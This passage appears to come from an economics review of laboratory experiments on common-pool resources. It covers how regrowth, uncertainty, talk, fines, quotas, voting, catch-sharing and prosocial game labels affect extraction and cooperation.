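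Self-interest alone is a poor explanation for the collapse in the version with a safe zone. Selfish players could have kept the resource, but only if they trusted one another to stay within the limit. When one greedy or nervous player exceeds it, the future becomes less certain for everyone, so the others have less to lose by exceeding it too. The request game has a similar coordination problem, so a label that made players expect restraint from one another might help here.

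Groups can do much better when the limit is sharp. Boldrini, Bosetti and Nunnari (2024), in *Negative Emission Technologies and Climate Cooperation*, used a pool that refills completely if the group takes no more than 50 units and is otherwise gone for good. There is no fixed last round. Suppose the pool holds K units, the safe total is T, and the group also receives a fixed income of W each round for as long as the game lasts. If everyone else takes an equal share of T, a player has to choose between that share in every round and a larger amount once. Writing d again for the value of a unit next round relative to a unit now, restraint is an equilibrium if

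d ≥ (K − T)/(W + K)

For example, if K and W are both 100 and T is 50, d only has to be at least 0.25. Grabbing everything is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because nobody can save the pool alone. Most groups still settled on restraint. Players can easily work out an equal share of a known limit, exceeding the limit ends the game for certain, and without a known last round there is no final stretch in which players stop caring about the future. Walker and Gardner's safe zone also had a known limit, but exceeding it only made destruction more likely, and the game could last no more than 20 rounds. The payoffs also differed, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

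Botelho and colleagues instead made the limit uncertain. Groups of six requested units from a pool for up to ten rounds, and the pool's size changed at random each round. In the more uncertain condition, every size from 150 to 850 units was equally likely. If the requests exceeded the pool, nobody got anything and the game ended. If all six players ask for 25 units every round, their requests never exceed the pool, and each player is sure to get 250 units over the ten rounds. But their model implies that selfish players would ask for about 117 each in the first round, which gives the group roughly a one in five chance of reaching the second. Each player can then expect only about 31 units from the whole game. The best plan for the group is to ask for 25 each until the last three rounds and gamble only then.

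In the experiment, groups often ended the game immediately, and they lasted longer when the range of possible pool sizes was narrower. Selfish players in this model conserve a pool of known size but destroy it when its size is uncertain enough. A failure to conserve a resource of uncertain size is therefore weaker evidence of poor coordination than Walker and Gardner's result.

### Faster regrowth

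Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, show that when a stock regrows fast enough, selfish players can preserve it indefinitely in equilibrium, so there is no commons dilemma. With slower regrowth, they deplete it. The stock in their game stops regrowing below a certain level, which Chapman considers unrealistic because even a few fish should produce some young.

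Before a laboratory game, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured whether each person would follow a costly rule. In the game, the stock survived only when it regrew fast and the group had enough rule-followers. In an earlier version of the paper, they also report that grouping people of the same type made the resource easier to manage. One possible reason is that rule-followers are predictable, which matters when restraint is worthwhile only if others hold back too. But people who follow costly rules may also be more patient or read instructions more carefully, and measuring rule-following beforehand doesn't rule out those explanations.

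In 2005, Pavitt and colleagues compared groups whose shared stock grew by either 20% or 50% a round, up to a fixed maximum. A group could sustainably take about a sixth of the full stock each round at the slower rate and a third at the faster one. Groups with the faster-growing stock earned more relative to the sustainable amount and divided what they took more evenly.

In a 2004 experiment by Fischer, Irlenbusch and Sadrieh, players did not stand to gain from their own restraint, because each group passed the stock on to a new group. Depending on the condition, the stock grew by 25%, grew by 85% or refilled completely between generations. The social optimum and the Nash level within each generation were the same in all three conditions, so selfish players had no reason to respond to the speed of regrowth. Extraction was between the social optimum and the Nash level in every condition, and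 it was closer to the optimum when regrowth was faster.

Earlier players showed less restraint when the stock regrew slowly, even though later players then needed more of it. With slow regrowth, the stock shrank even if players extracted only the social optimum, whereas with fast regrowth it grew even if they extracted at the Nash level. People may hold back more readily when they can see that it will do some good. Boldrini and colleagues note that experiments with successive generations usually find very little cooperation, though voting on how much to take can raise it.

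A larger starting stock protects a resource less reliably than faster regrowth does. Osés-Eraso and colleagues found in 2008 that students took less when the resource was scarce, and that an abundant resource was no more likely to survive. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game in Continuous Time*, however, Tasneem, Engle-Warnick and Benchekroun (2017) concluded that a healthy initial stock can improve how people use the resource. They let pairs of players adjust their extraction continuously, and found that aggressive strategies depended on the size of the starting stock. Pairs are much easier to coordinate than larger groups, which may explain some of the difference.

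### The threat of sudden loss

The survey of 123 experiments described earlier includes five on resources that could suffer a sudden loss. Players showed more restraint in three of them. In a request game by Blanco, Haller and Walker (2017), higher total requests made a shock more likely, and the shock could destroy 10%, 50% or 90% of the resource's value. Groups asked for less as a shock became more likely.

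The other two positive results come from Safarzynska (2017, 2018), who used shocks that struck regardless of what players did. Restraint is more surprising here, since a player who leaves units in a resource that may vanish is less likely to get them back. It disappeared when groups could donate part of their harvest to another group's resource, and also when they could steal from one another. The possibility of theft gives players an obvious reason to take units before somebody else does. The effect of donations is harder to explain, although players may have worried less about a loss that another group could replace.

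The two negative results are Walker and Gardner's experiment and Muller and Vickers' repetition of it. The safe zone reduced extraction at first, but participants later became less cautious. Counting three positive results out of five overstates the independent evidence, because one researcher produced two of the positive results and both negative results came from the same design.

People asked for more when they didn't know the size of a pool, but often took less when the uncertainty concerned a possible loss. Framing could explain this difference, since psychologists have long known that people treat losses differently from gains, but the experiments differ in their payoffs as well as their wording, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of framing.

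### Selfish, mistaken or impatient

Players may empty a lake for at least three reasons. They may understand the consequences but take the fish anyway because the others will bear most of the loss. They may misjudge how the stock regrows. Or they may prefer a fish now to several later. A prosocial label might reduce selfishness, but it won't correct mistakes about how fast fish breed.

In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (Moxnes, 1998), each participant had sole control of a simulated fishery and still overused it. Self-interest can't explain this, because a sole owner bears the whole loss from depletion. The natural explanation is that participants misunderstood the fishery's dynamics. In the lake above, for instance, someone who knows that taking 16 units a round is sustainable when 16 are left might keep taking 16 after the stock has fallen, even though the sustainable amount is then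 much lower.

Djiguemde's *A Survey on Dynamic Common Pool Resources* (2020) describes a later experiment by Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009) in which each participant managed a resource alone. The experiment varied what participants knew about the stock and its growth, which allows a more direct test for misunderstanding. If similar participants conserve more when they have better information but the same payoffs, then lack of understanding was part of the problem.

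Group experiments can separate selfishness from shortsightedness by comparing players' behaviour with three benchmarks: the social optimum, the Nash prediction and the myopic prediction. In these games, the Nash prediction assumes that selfish players look ahead, while the myopic prediction assumes that they maximise the current round's earnings and ignore what happens to the stock. Herr, Gardner and Walker used all three in a 1997 study in which groups of two and five pumped from a simulated groundwater basin. In some games the cost of pumping reset each round, and in others every unit pumped raised the cost for the rest of the game. When costs carried over, more players behaved myopically, and the groups earned less.

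Gardner and colleagues found something similar the same year in a groundwater game with ten players and up to ten rounds. In the first round, players ordered more water than the Nash prediction, which is the amount selfish players who looked ahead would have ordered. Pumping became unprofitable after two to four rounds. With five players and up to 20 rounds, the water lasted five to eight rounds, but players again began by taking more than the Nash prediction. Self-interest doesn't explain the extraction above that prediction.

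We can't tell from myopic play alone whether a player misunderstood the later consequences or didn't care about them. In most laboratory games, impatience is an unlikely reason. Experimenters usually pay participants at the end of the session, so a player doesn't get the money any sooner by taking a unit in round 1 instead of round 10. Boredom or a wish to finish sooner could still matter, but misunderstanding is more likely.

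Experimenters can give players a reason to be impatient by ending the game at random. In a fishery game by Mason and Phillips (1997), each round after the 35th had a one in five chance of being the last. A unit caught in the next round is then worth at most 0.8 of a unit caught now, so if fish regrow by only 20% per round, even a sole owner does better to catch them now. Mason and Phillips used a different growth rule and saw little extinction, but groups cooperated less when current catches raised future costs than when they raised only current costs.

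The changes that would best separate the explanations are these:

| Change to the game | If players are selfish | If they misjudge regrowth | If they are impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls the stock | Depletion stops | Depletion continues | Depletion continues |
| Players learn exactly how the stock regrows | Little change | Depletion falls | Little change |
| The game is more likely to continue | Depletion may fall if players can retaliate | Little change | Depletion falls |

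An experiment that changed only who controls the resource, or only how clear the information about regrowth is, could mislead. A sole owner has to predict only how the fish stock will change, while a member of a group also has to predict what the other players will do. Some of the improvement under sole ownership may therefore come from easier decisions. Testing both sole and shared control with clear and unclear information about regrowth would help show how much.

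People can also do reasonably well without solving the problem exactly. Tasneem and colleagues found that pairs who used rules of thumb ended up with stocks similar to those in the best equilibrium. Misjudgment is most dangerous when people keep taking an amount that works at a high stock even as the stock falls.

Buechel, Dubois and Fuerer (2025) designed the Sustainability Game, which covers both individual and shared problems. They model several people who make decisions about something they can conserve but not increase without limit, and they apply the game to personal health as well as natural resources. People who ruin their own health aren't competing with other users for it, so the health example shows that people can fail to conserve a resource without failing to cooperate.

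### Taking too little

Players can also be too cautious. If four players take only 2 units each from Chapman's lake every round, the stock settles at about 35 units and regrows by only about 8 a round, half the maximum. If they share the remaining stock in the last round, they finish with about 47 units each instead of 84. That is still much better than the 26 to 32 units in the run that ended in collapse, so a player who doesn't know how the stock regrows has good reason to take too little rather than too much.

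Tisserand, Hopfensitz and colleagues (2022), in *Management of common pool resources in a nation-wide experiment*, found that people in a one-shot game across France took more when regrowth was faster, but still less than was best for the group. The survey of 123 experiments counts this as support for the benefits of fast regrowth because the resource survived better. But a group that looks only at whether the resource survives will miss what it loses by taking too little.

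### Repairing the damage

A technology that repairs a depleted resource could make restraint seem unnecessary. Boldrini and colleagues tested this with carbon removal in mind, since it could undo earlier emissions. Their baseline was the game described above, in which play ends if the group takes more than 50 units in total. In four other conditions, a group that exceeded the limit could pay for repair if it was available. Repair cost the group either 25 or 75 units, and was available either always or half the time. Each of the five conditions had 120 participants.

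Players chose their repair payments at the same time. If the payments fell short, the players lost both the money and the resource. Repair created a second collective problem because each player would rather have the others pay.

Groups relied heavily on repair only when it was cheap and certain. In the other conditions most groups kept to the limit, as they did when repair was impossible. The pool held more than 75 units, so a group that took everything and paid 25 to restore it would keep more than the 50 it could take by conserving. Yet the option to repair did not make the resource last longer or raise earnings, and it made earnings within groups more unequal. Some players probably took the full amount and left the others to pay for the repair.

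## Experiments with talk, penalties and voted limits

Talk, like a label, does not change a game's payoffs, so experiments with talk are the closest comparison for the framing experiments. Fines, quotas and binding votes do change what a player can gain by taking more.

### Why promises should do nothing

Suppose the four players of the worked example agree to take 25 units each. Each then chooses in private, and taking 60 earns 1,400 points more than keeping the promise. Selfish players would therefore promise anything and ignore it, and since everyone can foresee this, nobody would believe them. Economists call such promises cheap talk. Talking again before every round shouldn't help if the players know which round is the last. Nobody would keep a promise in that round, so nobody would have a reason to keep one in the round before, and so on back to the first. Threats fail for the same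 reason.

The argument is weaker for the request game, because once players agree on a division, none of them has a reason to depart from it. Even selfish players could therefore settle on a division by talking.

Theory also predicts that fines won't work if players have to pay to impose them. A selfish player won't spend money to punish someone in the last round, when there is no later behaviour to influence. The threat of a fine is therefore not credible in that round and, by the same reasoning, in any earlier one.

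Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested both predictions in repeated common-pool games. Some groups met face to face once, and others met before every round. Some could fine one another without talking, and some could do both. To fine somebody, a player paid a fee. The experimenters never enforced an agreement, and players always made their choices anonymously. Ostrom summarises the results for the 8-player investment game:

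| Condition | Share of maximum rent | Share after fees and fines | Agreements broken | Degree of cooperation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens, no talk or fines | 21% | – | – | −0.14 |
| 25 tokens, talk once | 55% | – | 25% | 0.14 |
| 25 tokens, talk before every round | 73% | – | 13% | 0.33 |
| 25 tokens, fines without talk | 37% | 9% | – | −0.02 |
| 25 tokens, talk once, fines imposed | 85% | 67% | – | 0.50 |
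| 25 tokens, talk, then a vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% | 4% | 0.66 |
| 10 tokens, no talk or fines | 34% | – | – | −0.04 |
| 10 tokens, talk before every round | 99% | – | – | 0.87 |

The last column converts each share of rent before fees and fines into the degree of cooperation. The conversion assumes that a group took the same total in every round. Groups lose some rent when their total varies between rounds, so the true scores are at least as high as those shown.

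Talk appears to have a larger effect in the rent column than in the cooperation column. One conversation raised the rent from 21% to 55% of the maximum, but this requires cutting extraction by only about a quarter of the distance between the Nash level and the optimum, because the first cuts from heavy overextraction raise the rent most. Framing experiments usually report how much people take, so the last column is the fairer comparison for them.

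When players could fine one another but not talk, groups ended up worse off than with no fines. Players fined one another far more than theory predicts, and mostly fined those who took the most, but what they spent and lost on fines exceeded what the group gained from lower extraction. Ostrom thinks players got some personal satisfaction from fining heavy users and people they suspected of having fined them.

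Fines worked much better when groups could also talk. Even so, groups with imposed fines and a single conversation earned 67% of the rent, less than the 73% earned by groups that talked before every round and fined nobody. Groups that voted to adopt fines earned 90%, but people who can agree on a system of fines might have kept their promises without one.

Talk helped even when players had to pay for it. In some sessions, the group could meet only if enough members contributed money, so they played a public goods game before the main one. Those groups earned around 80% of the maximum, compared with 34% for groups that could not talk. Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014) also found that groups did better with costly talk, and that restricting their conversation hurt them more than restricting what they knew about the resource and one another. The survey of 123 experiments found that talk helped in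 all 24 experiments that tested it, the most consistent result for any remedy it covers.

### What groups did with the conversation

Groups usually began by working out which total would earn the most, and then agreed on a formula for dividing it. Those that met again also used the time to complain. They knew the total but not who had taken what, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but could only scold the whole group.

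Knowing the best joint strategy is not enough to make players follow it. In a 1995 experiment, Moir told players which joint strategy would earn the group the most. Extraction changed in the next round, then returned to its previous level. Isaac, McCue and Plott had found in 1985 that the same kind of information did not increase cooperation in a public goods game either. To cooperate, players also have to believe that the others will keep to the strategy, and an announcement by the experimenter gives them no reason to believe that.

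An agreement gives group members some reason to trust one another, and each round in which the group's total extraction matches what they agreed gives them more. This may be why the benefits of repeated talk can outlast the talk. In a 2013 experiment by Janssen, groups could talk only during the first half of the session, and their resource was in much the same state in the second half. The effect of a single conversation, by contrast, wears off fairly quickly.

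A prosocial label might, like talk, make players expect more restraint from one another. But players who read a label have not promised anything, and nobody can scold them for ignoring it. If talk works mainly through promises and scolding, a label should have a much smaller effect than a conversation, and that effect should fade, as it did with Moir's announcement.

### Fines without an explanation

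In the investment game, each player chooses one number per round. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, built a game closer to a fishery, where people continuously decide where to go and how fast to harvest. Five players moved figures around a grid of 29 by 29 cells and pressed a key to collect tokens worth two cents each. How fast tokens grew back depended on how densely they covered the grid. Each period lasted four minutes and started with 210 tokens. A group that grabbed everything would collect little more than 210, while a group that kept the grid about half full until shortly before the end could expect up to 665.

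Each group played six periods. In three, players could neither talk nor punish. In the other three, depending on the group, they could chat by text before each period, pay one token to take two from another player, or do both. Some groups played the three periods without talk or penalties first, and the others played them last. This made six combinations of treatment and order, each played by five or six groups, for a total of 33 groups. Using both orders shows whether an effect lasts after talk or penalties are removed.

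Groups that started with the bare version emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and were faster in the second and third periods than in the first. Groups that could chat often agreed to leave the grid alone for a set time so that it could fill up. The estimates of Janssen and colleagues imply that a group that started with the bare version and then got chat collected about 270 tokens in its third bare period and about 440 in its third period with chat. On the range from 210 to 665 tokens, that is a rise from roughly an eighth of the way up to halfway. In groups that started with chat, the gain persisted after they could no longer chat.

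Fines alone produced no gain. Groups collected fewer tokens when they moved from three periods with neither talk nor fines to three with fines only. The fines themselves can't account for much of this drop, since players punished each other only about three times a period, which destroyed about nine tokens. Groups that couldn't talk also tended to get worse with practice. After allowing for this, the estimated immediate effect of fines on the harvest is close to zero, so there was no extra harvest to offset the tokens they destroyed.

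One reason is that a player who lost two tokens couldn't tell why. The punisher might have objected to the player's speed, where they were collecting, or how much they already had. Players who had been fined slowed down if they could chat, but otherwise went on to behave like everybody else. Many players who couldn't chat also gave fear of retaliation as a reason for not punishing. Players retaliated after 13% of punishments without chat and 9% with it.

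Groups that had both chat and fines lost their gains when the experimenters took both away, but only if they had used the fines. Janssen and colleagues suspect that punishment erodes agreements. Another possible explanation is that groups used fines because somebody was already breaking the agreement.

*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a similar result from another experiment with nonlinear payoffs. Peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not players could talk, and talking made punishment unnecessary. Punishment has worked better in linear public goods games, probably because the group always gains when a player contributes another token, so everyone can recognise a free-rider. In a commons, a harvest of 30 may be excessive or harmless depending on what the others take, and players who haven't agreed on a limit have no shared standard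 for who deserves a fine.

### Who pays to punish

Everyone benefits from punishment, but nobody wants to pay for it. In the worked example, a player who takes 60 while the others take 25 costs each of them 875 points. Suppose one of the three could pay 1,000 points to impose a fine that would have kept the fourth player to 25. The three would gain 2,625 points in total, but the one who paid would end up 125 points worse off than if they had put up with the cheating. At 500 points, the fine would be worth paying for, but each of the three would still prefer somebody else to do it. Economists call this a second-order problem, because the group has to solve it before it can solve the original problem of overextraction.

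Real players do pay to punish others, often too readily. Groups may punish too little to deter anyone, or spend more on punishment than they gain from it. The survey found a substantial gain in efficiency in only 1 of 7 experiments on peer punishment. In several of the others, punishment reduced extraction, but by too little to cover its cost.

An obvious remedy is to punish people who don't contribute to punishment. Safarzynska tested this in 2020 by letting players pay a tax for the right to penalize others for taking too much. In one condition, anyone who didn't pay the tax could also be penalized if at least one player had paid. Far more players paid and fewer groups exhausted the resource, but efficiency rose only slightly. Rewards may work better. McCusker and Carnevale (1995) let players fund either a bonus for whoever took the least or a penalty for whoever took the most, and only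 the bonus clearly reduced extraction.

### Quotas and warnings

If an outside authority does the punishing, players no longer have to decide who pays for it, but the authority has to catch people who break the rules. Experiments with quotas typically use a 10% or 20% chance of inspection and a low fine. In the worked example, a player limited to 25 units gains 1,400 points by taking 60. To deter a player who cares only about average earnings, the fine would have to be at least 14,000 points with a 10% chance of inspection, or 2,800 with a 50% chance. The larger fine is nearly three rounds' income at the optimum.

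By this reasoning, weakly enforced quotas should do almost nothing, and the reduction in extraction lasted in only 2 of the 6 experiments in the survey. But more enforcement is not always better. Leibbrandt and Lynham (2018) compared quotas with no inspections, a 10% chance of a penalty and a 50% chance, which was high enough in theory to deter cheating. The 10% version had the least effect. A quota with no penalty relies on people's sense of obligation, and a small penalty may lead them to calculate whether cheating is profitable. People also complied less when the quotas seemed unfair, for example when those who had taken the most in the past received the largest shares.

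Penalties for one kind of misbehavior can also increase another. In an experiment by Bell, Petersen and Hautaluoma (1989), players could take tokens from the common pool or steal tokens that others had already taken. A higher chance of punishment for overusing the pool led to less overuse and more theft, and a higher chance of punishment for theft had the opposite effect.

Warnings and feedback, like framing, change no payoffs. Telling people how heavily their group was using the resource reduced extraction or improved efficiency in 8 of 10 experiments. In an investment game, players who learn that others are taking too much could cut back out of self-interest, because the resource then gives a poor return. In a pool that can run out, the same news can be a reason to take more before it is gone, and Parks and colleagues (2017) found that warnings made people take more.

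In several of these experiments, the researchers chose the messages in advance, regardless of what the group had done. They used this deception because honest warnings would go to the groups that overused the resource, and comparing those groups with others would make warnings look harmful. People don't accept such messages uncritically. Joireman and colleagues (2009) found that warnings of an immediate crisis worked better than warnings of a possible later one, and that each additional warning had less effect. In an experiment by Vasi and Macy (2003), news of a crisis reduced extraction only if players were also told that their own restraint made a difference. In one experiment, praise and blame for individual choices worked only alongside a moral message.

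### Limits that players vote for

Unlike a promise, a vote binds the players, because the experimenters impose the result. In the worked example, a player earns 4,900 points under a binding limit of 25 each and 4,000 with no limit, so even a selfish player should vote for the limit.

But a vote also lets a majority benefit at the minority's expense. Three of the four players could vote to split the optimal 100 units equally among themselves and leave the fourth with none. They would earn about 5,733 points each, and the fourth would earn only the 2,400 available outside the resource. The group would still extract the efficient amount, so someone who measured only efficiency would not notice the problem. A unanimity rule prevents this, but it also lets any one player block an agreement.

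*Collective Choice in the Commons* (Walker, Gardner and colleagues, 2000) compared majority and unanimity voting. Players proposed allocations and voted on them anonymously, without the face-to-face contact that might explain some of the success of talk. Both rules raised efficiency substantially. When a proposal passed, efficiency came close to 100%, and unanimity did slightly better than majority voting at reducing overextraction. Efficiency also rose in rounds when no proposal passed and players were free to take what they liked. In those rounds, players had still learned from the proposals what the others considered reasonable.

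In a later experiment by Silva and colleagues (2021), groups could vote for a quota after two rounds in which the resource declined. Voluntary quotas and quotas with a possible penalty both brought extraction close to the efficient level. The result also suggests that a limit people have chosen can hold without enforcement, at least for the two rounds that followed the vote.

Voting works less well when the players differ or when the result binds only some of them. Margreiter and colleagues (2005) found that groups were much less likely to pass a proposal if some members had higher extraction costs than others. Bernard and colleagues (2013) divided groups of nine into three subgroups. Imposing the median vote of all nine members reduced extraction, but the benefit faded when each subgroup voted only on its own limit.

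### Voting on behalf of later groups

In those games, voters benefited from the limits they chose. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) removed that incentive. Each "generation" of five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each person could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next five people. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another. A selfish player would take 20 and vote for 20, since restraint benefits only strangers who come later.

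When people chose individually, 68% took 10 or less, their fair share of the sustainable amount, but that was too few to sustain most pools. Of the 18 pools due to continue to a second generation, only 4 survived the first. Two were left in the third generation and none in the fourth. In another 20 pools, each person proposed an amount and everyone in the generation received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived for as long as they ran.

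Most of the difference comes from how many cooperators, meaning people who take 10 or less, the pool needs to survive. If cooperators take exactly 10 and others take more, a pool whose five users choose individually survives only if all five are cooperators. When 68% of people cooperate, that happens about 15% of the time. Under the median rule, the pool survives if at least three are cooperators, which happens about 81% of the time.

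The vote also changed people's choices, raising the share of cooperators to 88%. This increases the chance that a group has at least three cooperators, and so that its pool survives a generation, from 81% to 98.6%. Over 15 generations, the share of pools that survive rises from about 4% to about 81%. Hauser and colleagues obtained 84% in simulations that drew at random on their participants' decisions. They attribute the change to conditional cooperation, since people who are willing to hold back if others do can vote for restraint without risking being the only one to hold back.

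This reassurance disappears if the vote doesn't bind everyone. In a further treatment, three of the five players were bound by the median of their own votes, and the other two could take as much as they liked. In the simulations, only 1.5% of pools under this rule lasted 15 generations.

Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, ran a similar game online with a limit of 40 units. Some participants knew the limit, and others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. They also estimated how many pools would have survived if the median rule had applied to the choices people made without a vote:

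| | Known limit | Uncertain limit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choices | 19% | 8% |
| Same choices, median rule applied afterwards | 33% | 56% |
| Actual voting | 90% | 78% |

The figures are the share of pools that refill in each generation, from simulations that reshuffled participants into new groups. About four fifths of the improvement with a known limit came from people proposing less than they would have taken without a vote. When the limit was uncertain, about two thirds came from the voting rule itself, which cancels out extreme choices. Each condition had only ten pools, so the split is imprecise, but the vote made a large difference in both cases.

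The main results of the grid experiment and the original voting experiment have been replicated. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments with samples about five times as large as the originals on average. Thirteen replicated, and across all 21 the effects averaged about half the original size. FORRT, which keeps an online record of replications, lists both experiments among the successes.

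### Sharing the catch

A group can also weaken the incentive to take too much by making its members share what they extract. Suppose the four players of the worked example must put a fraction s of their harvest into a pot that they divide equally. When everyone takes x, one more unit adds 240 − 5x to a player's own harvest, and a quarter of what it adds to the group's harvest is 60 − 2x. A selfish player stops where the extra income equals the 40 points that a token earns elsewhere:

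(1 − s)(240 − 5x) + s(60 − 2x) = 40

With no sharing, x is 40, the Nash level. Sharing 30% lowers it to about 36, sharing 60% lowers it to about 29, and sharing 71% lowers it to the optimum of 25. Sharing works because people put less effort into fishing when they receive only part of their catch. This offsets the incentive to take too much, although the same drop in effort would be a problem in a public goods game.

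Jung (2025), in *Essays in Experimental and Health Economics*, tested compulsory sharing of 30% and 60% in the laboratory. As the shared fraction rose, extraction fell closer to the social optimum. This works even if players don't trust or care about one another, but somebody has to choose the right fraction. If the four players in the example shared everything, they would take 10 units each and earn 4,000 points, the same as they earn at the Nash level with no sharing.

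## Experiments that rename the game: self-serving and prosocial labels

Renaming a game is a lighter intervention than letting the players talk. Early experimenters changed more than the name. In 1958 Deutsch asked some players to think of themselves as partners and others to care only about winning as much money as they could, which comes close to telling people what to do. Later researchers kept the instructions neutral and changed only the game's name.

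Many of these experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Liberman, Samuels and Ross published the best-known experiment in 2004. In it, 48 male college students played seven rounds of the game, which was called the "Community Game" for some and the "Wall Street Game" for others. Cooperation was about 35 percentage points higher in the Community Game.

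The experiment also tested whether players' reputations predicted their choices. Peers had picked the players according to how likely they seemed to cooperate (Ellingsen, Johannesson, Mollerstrom and colleagues, 2012, *Social Framing Effects*), but these reputations did not predict who cooperated. Liberman and colleagues found a similar effect of the name among 40 Israeli pilot trainees, who played either the "Kommuna Game" or the "Bursa Game" (a bursa is a stock exchange). The trainees expected more first-round cooperation in the Kommuna Game, but their flight instructors expected no difference. College students who had not played also failed to foresee how much the name would matter.

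Reputations may have failed to predict cooperation only because peers are bad at guessing one another's character. Later experimenters measured people's generosity directly and found that it predicted cooperation under some of the game's names.

### How large the effect is

If half of the 48 students played under each name, each cooperation rate comes from 24 people. For a single choice, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about 28 percentage points. Seven rounds provide more data than one, but partners react to each other, so an early defection can lead to more defection in later rounds, and there were only 24 pairs. The experiment is good evidence that the name made some difference, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

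Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it. Suppose the true gap is 18.5 points, which is what Ellingsen and colleagues later found with far more people. With 24 people per name making one choice each, a gap would have to be at least about 27 points to be statistically significant, and only about a quarter of experiments would find one that large. The average gap in that quarter would be about 35 points. The first estimate is therefore about what we would expect from a small experiment that happened to find a significant gap. A drop by half is also typical of the 21 replications by Camerer and colleagues described earlier. Some of the difference could still be real, since Liberman and colleagues' players had seven rounds in which a small initial gap could grow, and Ellingsen and colleagues' players had one.

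*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold and colleagues, 2023) collects 11 experiments on labels, all with real money. The gap in the table below is the difference between labels in the share of people who cooperated or, in public goods games, in the share of their tokens that people contributed. A positive gap means more cooperation under the label listed first.

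| Year | Names compared | Group size | Participants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Community, Wall Street | 2 | not reported | more than double the cooperation |
| 2004 | Community, Wall Street | 2 | 48 | +34.6 |
| 2012 | Community, Stock Market | 2 | 448 | +18.5 |
| 2015 | Community, Banker | 2 | 52 | −8.9 |
| 2020 | Community, Stock Exchange | 2 | 204 | +10.7 |
| 2009 | Community, Stock Exchange | 4 | 93 | −0.5 |
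| 2014 | Teamwork, Paying Taxes | 4 | 528 | +8.7 |
| 2004 | Community, neutral | 10 | 40 | +20.7 |
| 2011 | Community, neutral | 3 | 117 | negative, size not reported |
| 2014 | Contribution, neutral | 2 | 204 | positive, size not reported |
| 2018 | Tax Avoidance, neutral | 4 | 95 | −2 |

Only about half of the 448 people in the 2012 experiment played the standard game, and only about a third of the 528 in the 2014 experiment saw a label, so the relevant samples are smaller than these totals. After allowing for this, the three two-player experiments since 2004 that compared a prosocial with a self-serving name show an average gap of about 12 points, and the two experiments with groups of four show a gap of between 5 and 6.

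These experiments don't establish that labels have less effect in larger groups, such as those that share a fishery. The two-player games offered a yes-or-no choice, while players in the larger groups chose how much to contribute, and the labels also differed. The experiment with the largest groups also found one of the largest gaps, though it had only 20 people in each condition, and its instructions worked the idea of community into the description, for example by calling the pot the "community box".

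The negative results warrant as much caution as the positive ones. The 2015 experiment had 52 participants, so its −8.9-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points and is compatible with a true gap of +18. The −2 for "Tax Avoidance" is unsurprising, since one would expect such a name to lower contributions.

None of the four comparisons with a neutral description was statistically significant, possibly because people already treat an unnamed game as a cooperative one. In the 2014 prisoner's dilemma in the table, Engel and Rand found that Americans recruited online played the neutral version much like the versions with cooperative names, but cooperated substantially less under a competitive name. If that holds generally, most of the gap between "Community" and "Wall Street" arises because the self-serving name reduces cooperation, and a group that wants more restraint would gain little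 from a nicer name.

### Wants or expectations

As Gerlach and Jaeger (2016) note in *Another frame, another game?*, researchers have documented framing effects much better than they have explained them. Most explanations of label effects, and of framing effects in general, are that the wording changes either what people want or what they expect of others.

The payoffs that Ellingsen and colleagues used, in Swedish kronor, show how expectations could be enough. Two cooperators earned 50 each and two defectors 20 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 5. A selfish player defects whatever the game is called. But suppose a player feels so bad about exploiting a cooperative partner that the 80 kronor are worth only 40 to them. This player would rather cooperate with a cooperator (50 against 40) and defect against a defector (20 against 5). If p is the chance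 that the partner cooperates, cooperating is better when

50p + 5(1 − p) > 40p + 20(1 − p)

which means when p is above 0.6. A name that raises the player's estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.7 turns them from a defector into a cooperator, although they want exactly what they wanted before. Players like this one are conditional cooperators.

The difference matters in practice. If a name works by changing expectations, it should stop working once people can see what others have done.

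Ellingsen and colleagues tested this by changing the order of moves. When both players chose simultaneously, 26.4% cooperated in the "Stock Market Game" and 44.9% in the "Community Game". In a later experiment, 272 students played one after the other, and the second player said in advance how they would respond to either first move, so they didn't have to guess what the first player would do. If the word "community" had made second players more generous, more of them should have returned cooperation with cooperation. The difference in how often they did so under the two names was close to zero, and first movers' choices did not differ significantly either.

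Ellingsen and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. The simultaneous games took place in 2006 and 2007 and the sequential ones in 2009, after a financial crisis that may have changed what students associated with stock markets. The sequential game also used only students from the Stockholm School of Economics, where the gap in the simultaneous game had been only 14 points. With about 68 second movers per name, the margin of error is about 17 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a 14-point effect. A single experiment that randomly assigned people to simultaneous or sequential play would be more convincing.

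Another part of the study is evidence against simple versions of both explanations. Some participants played against a passive recipient who knew nothing about the game. A computer made the recipient's choices and cooperated as often as real players had under the same name. Participants knew this, so their expectations and any goodwill the name inspired should have been the same as in the ordinary game. Yet the gap between the two names almost disappeared, with 26.8% cooperating under one and 28.7% under the other. It was also absent when the recipient could see the game and the participant's choice, which counts against the idea that people cooperate in a "Community Game" to look good.

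Ellingsen and colleagues favour a more specific explanation, that people want to be generous to those they believe are generous too. If so, a game's name can raise cooperation by making players think better of one another, but players learn nothing from a computer's choice about the person who receives the money. This explanation fits the results, though the researchers had expected them to come from a desire to look good, and thought of the sequential test only after the first two experiments.

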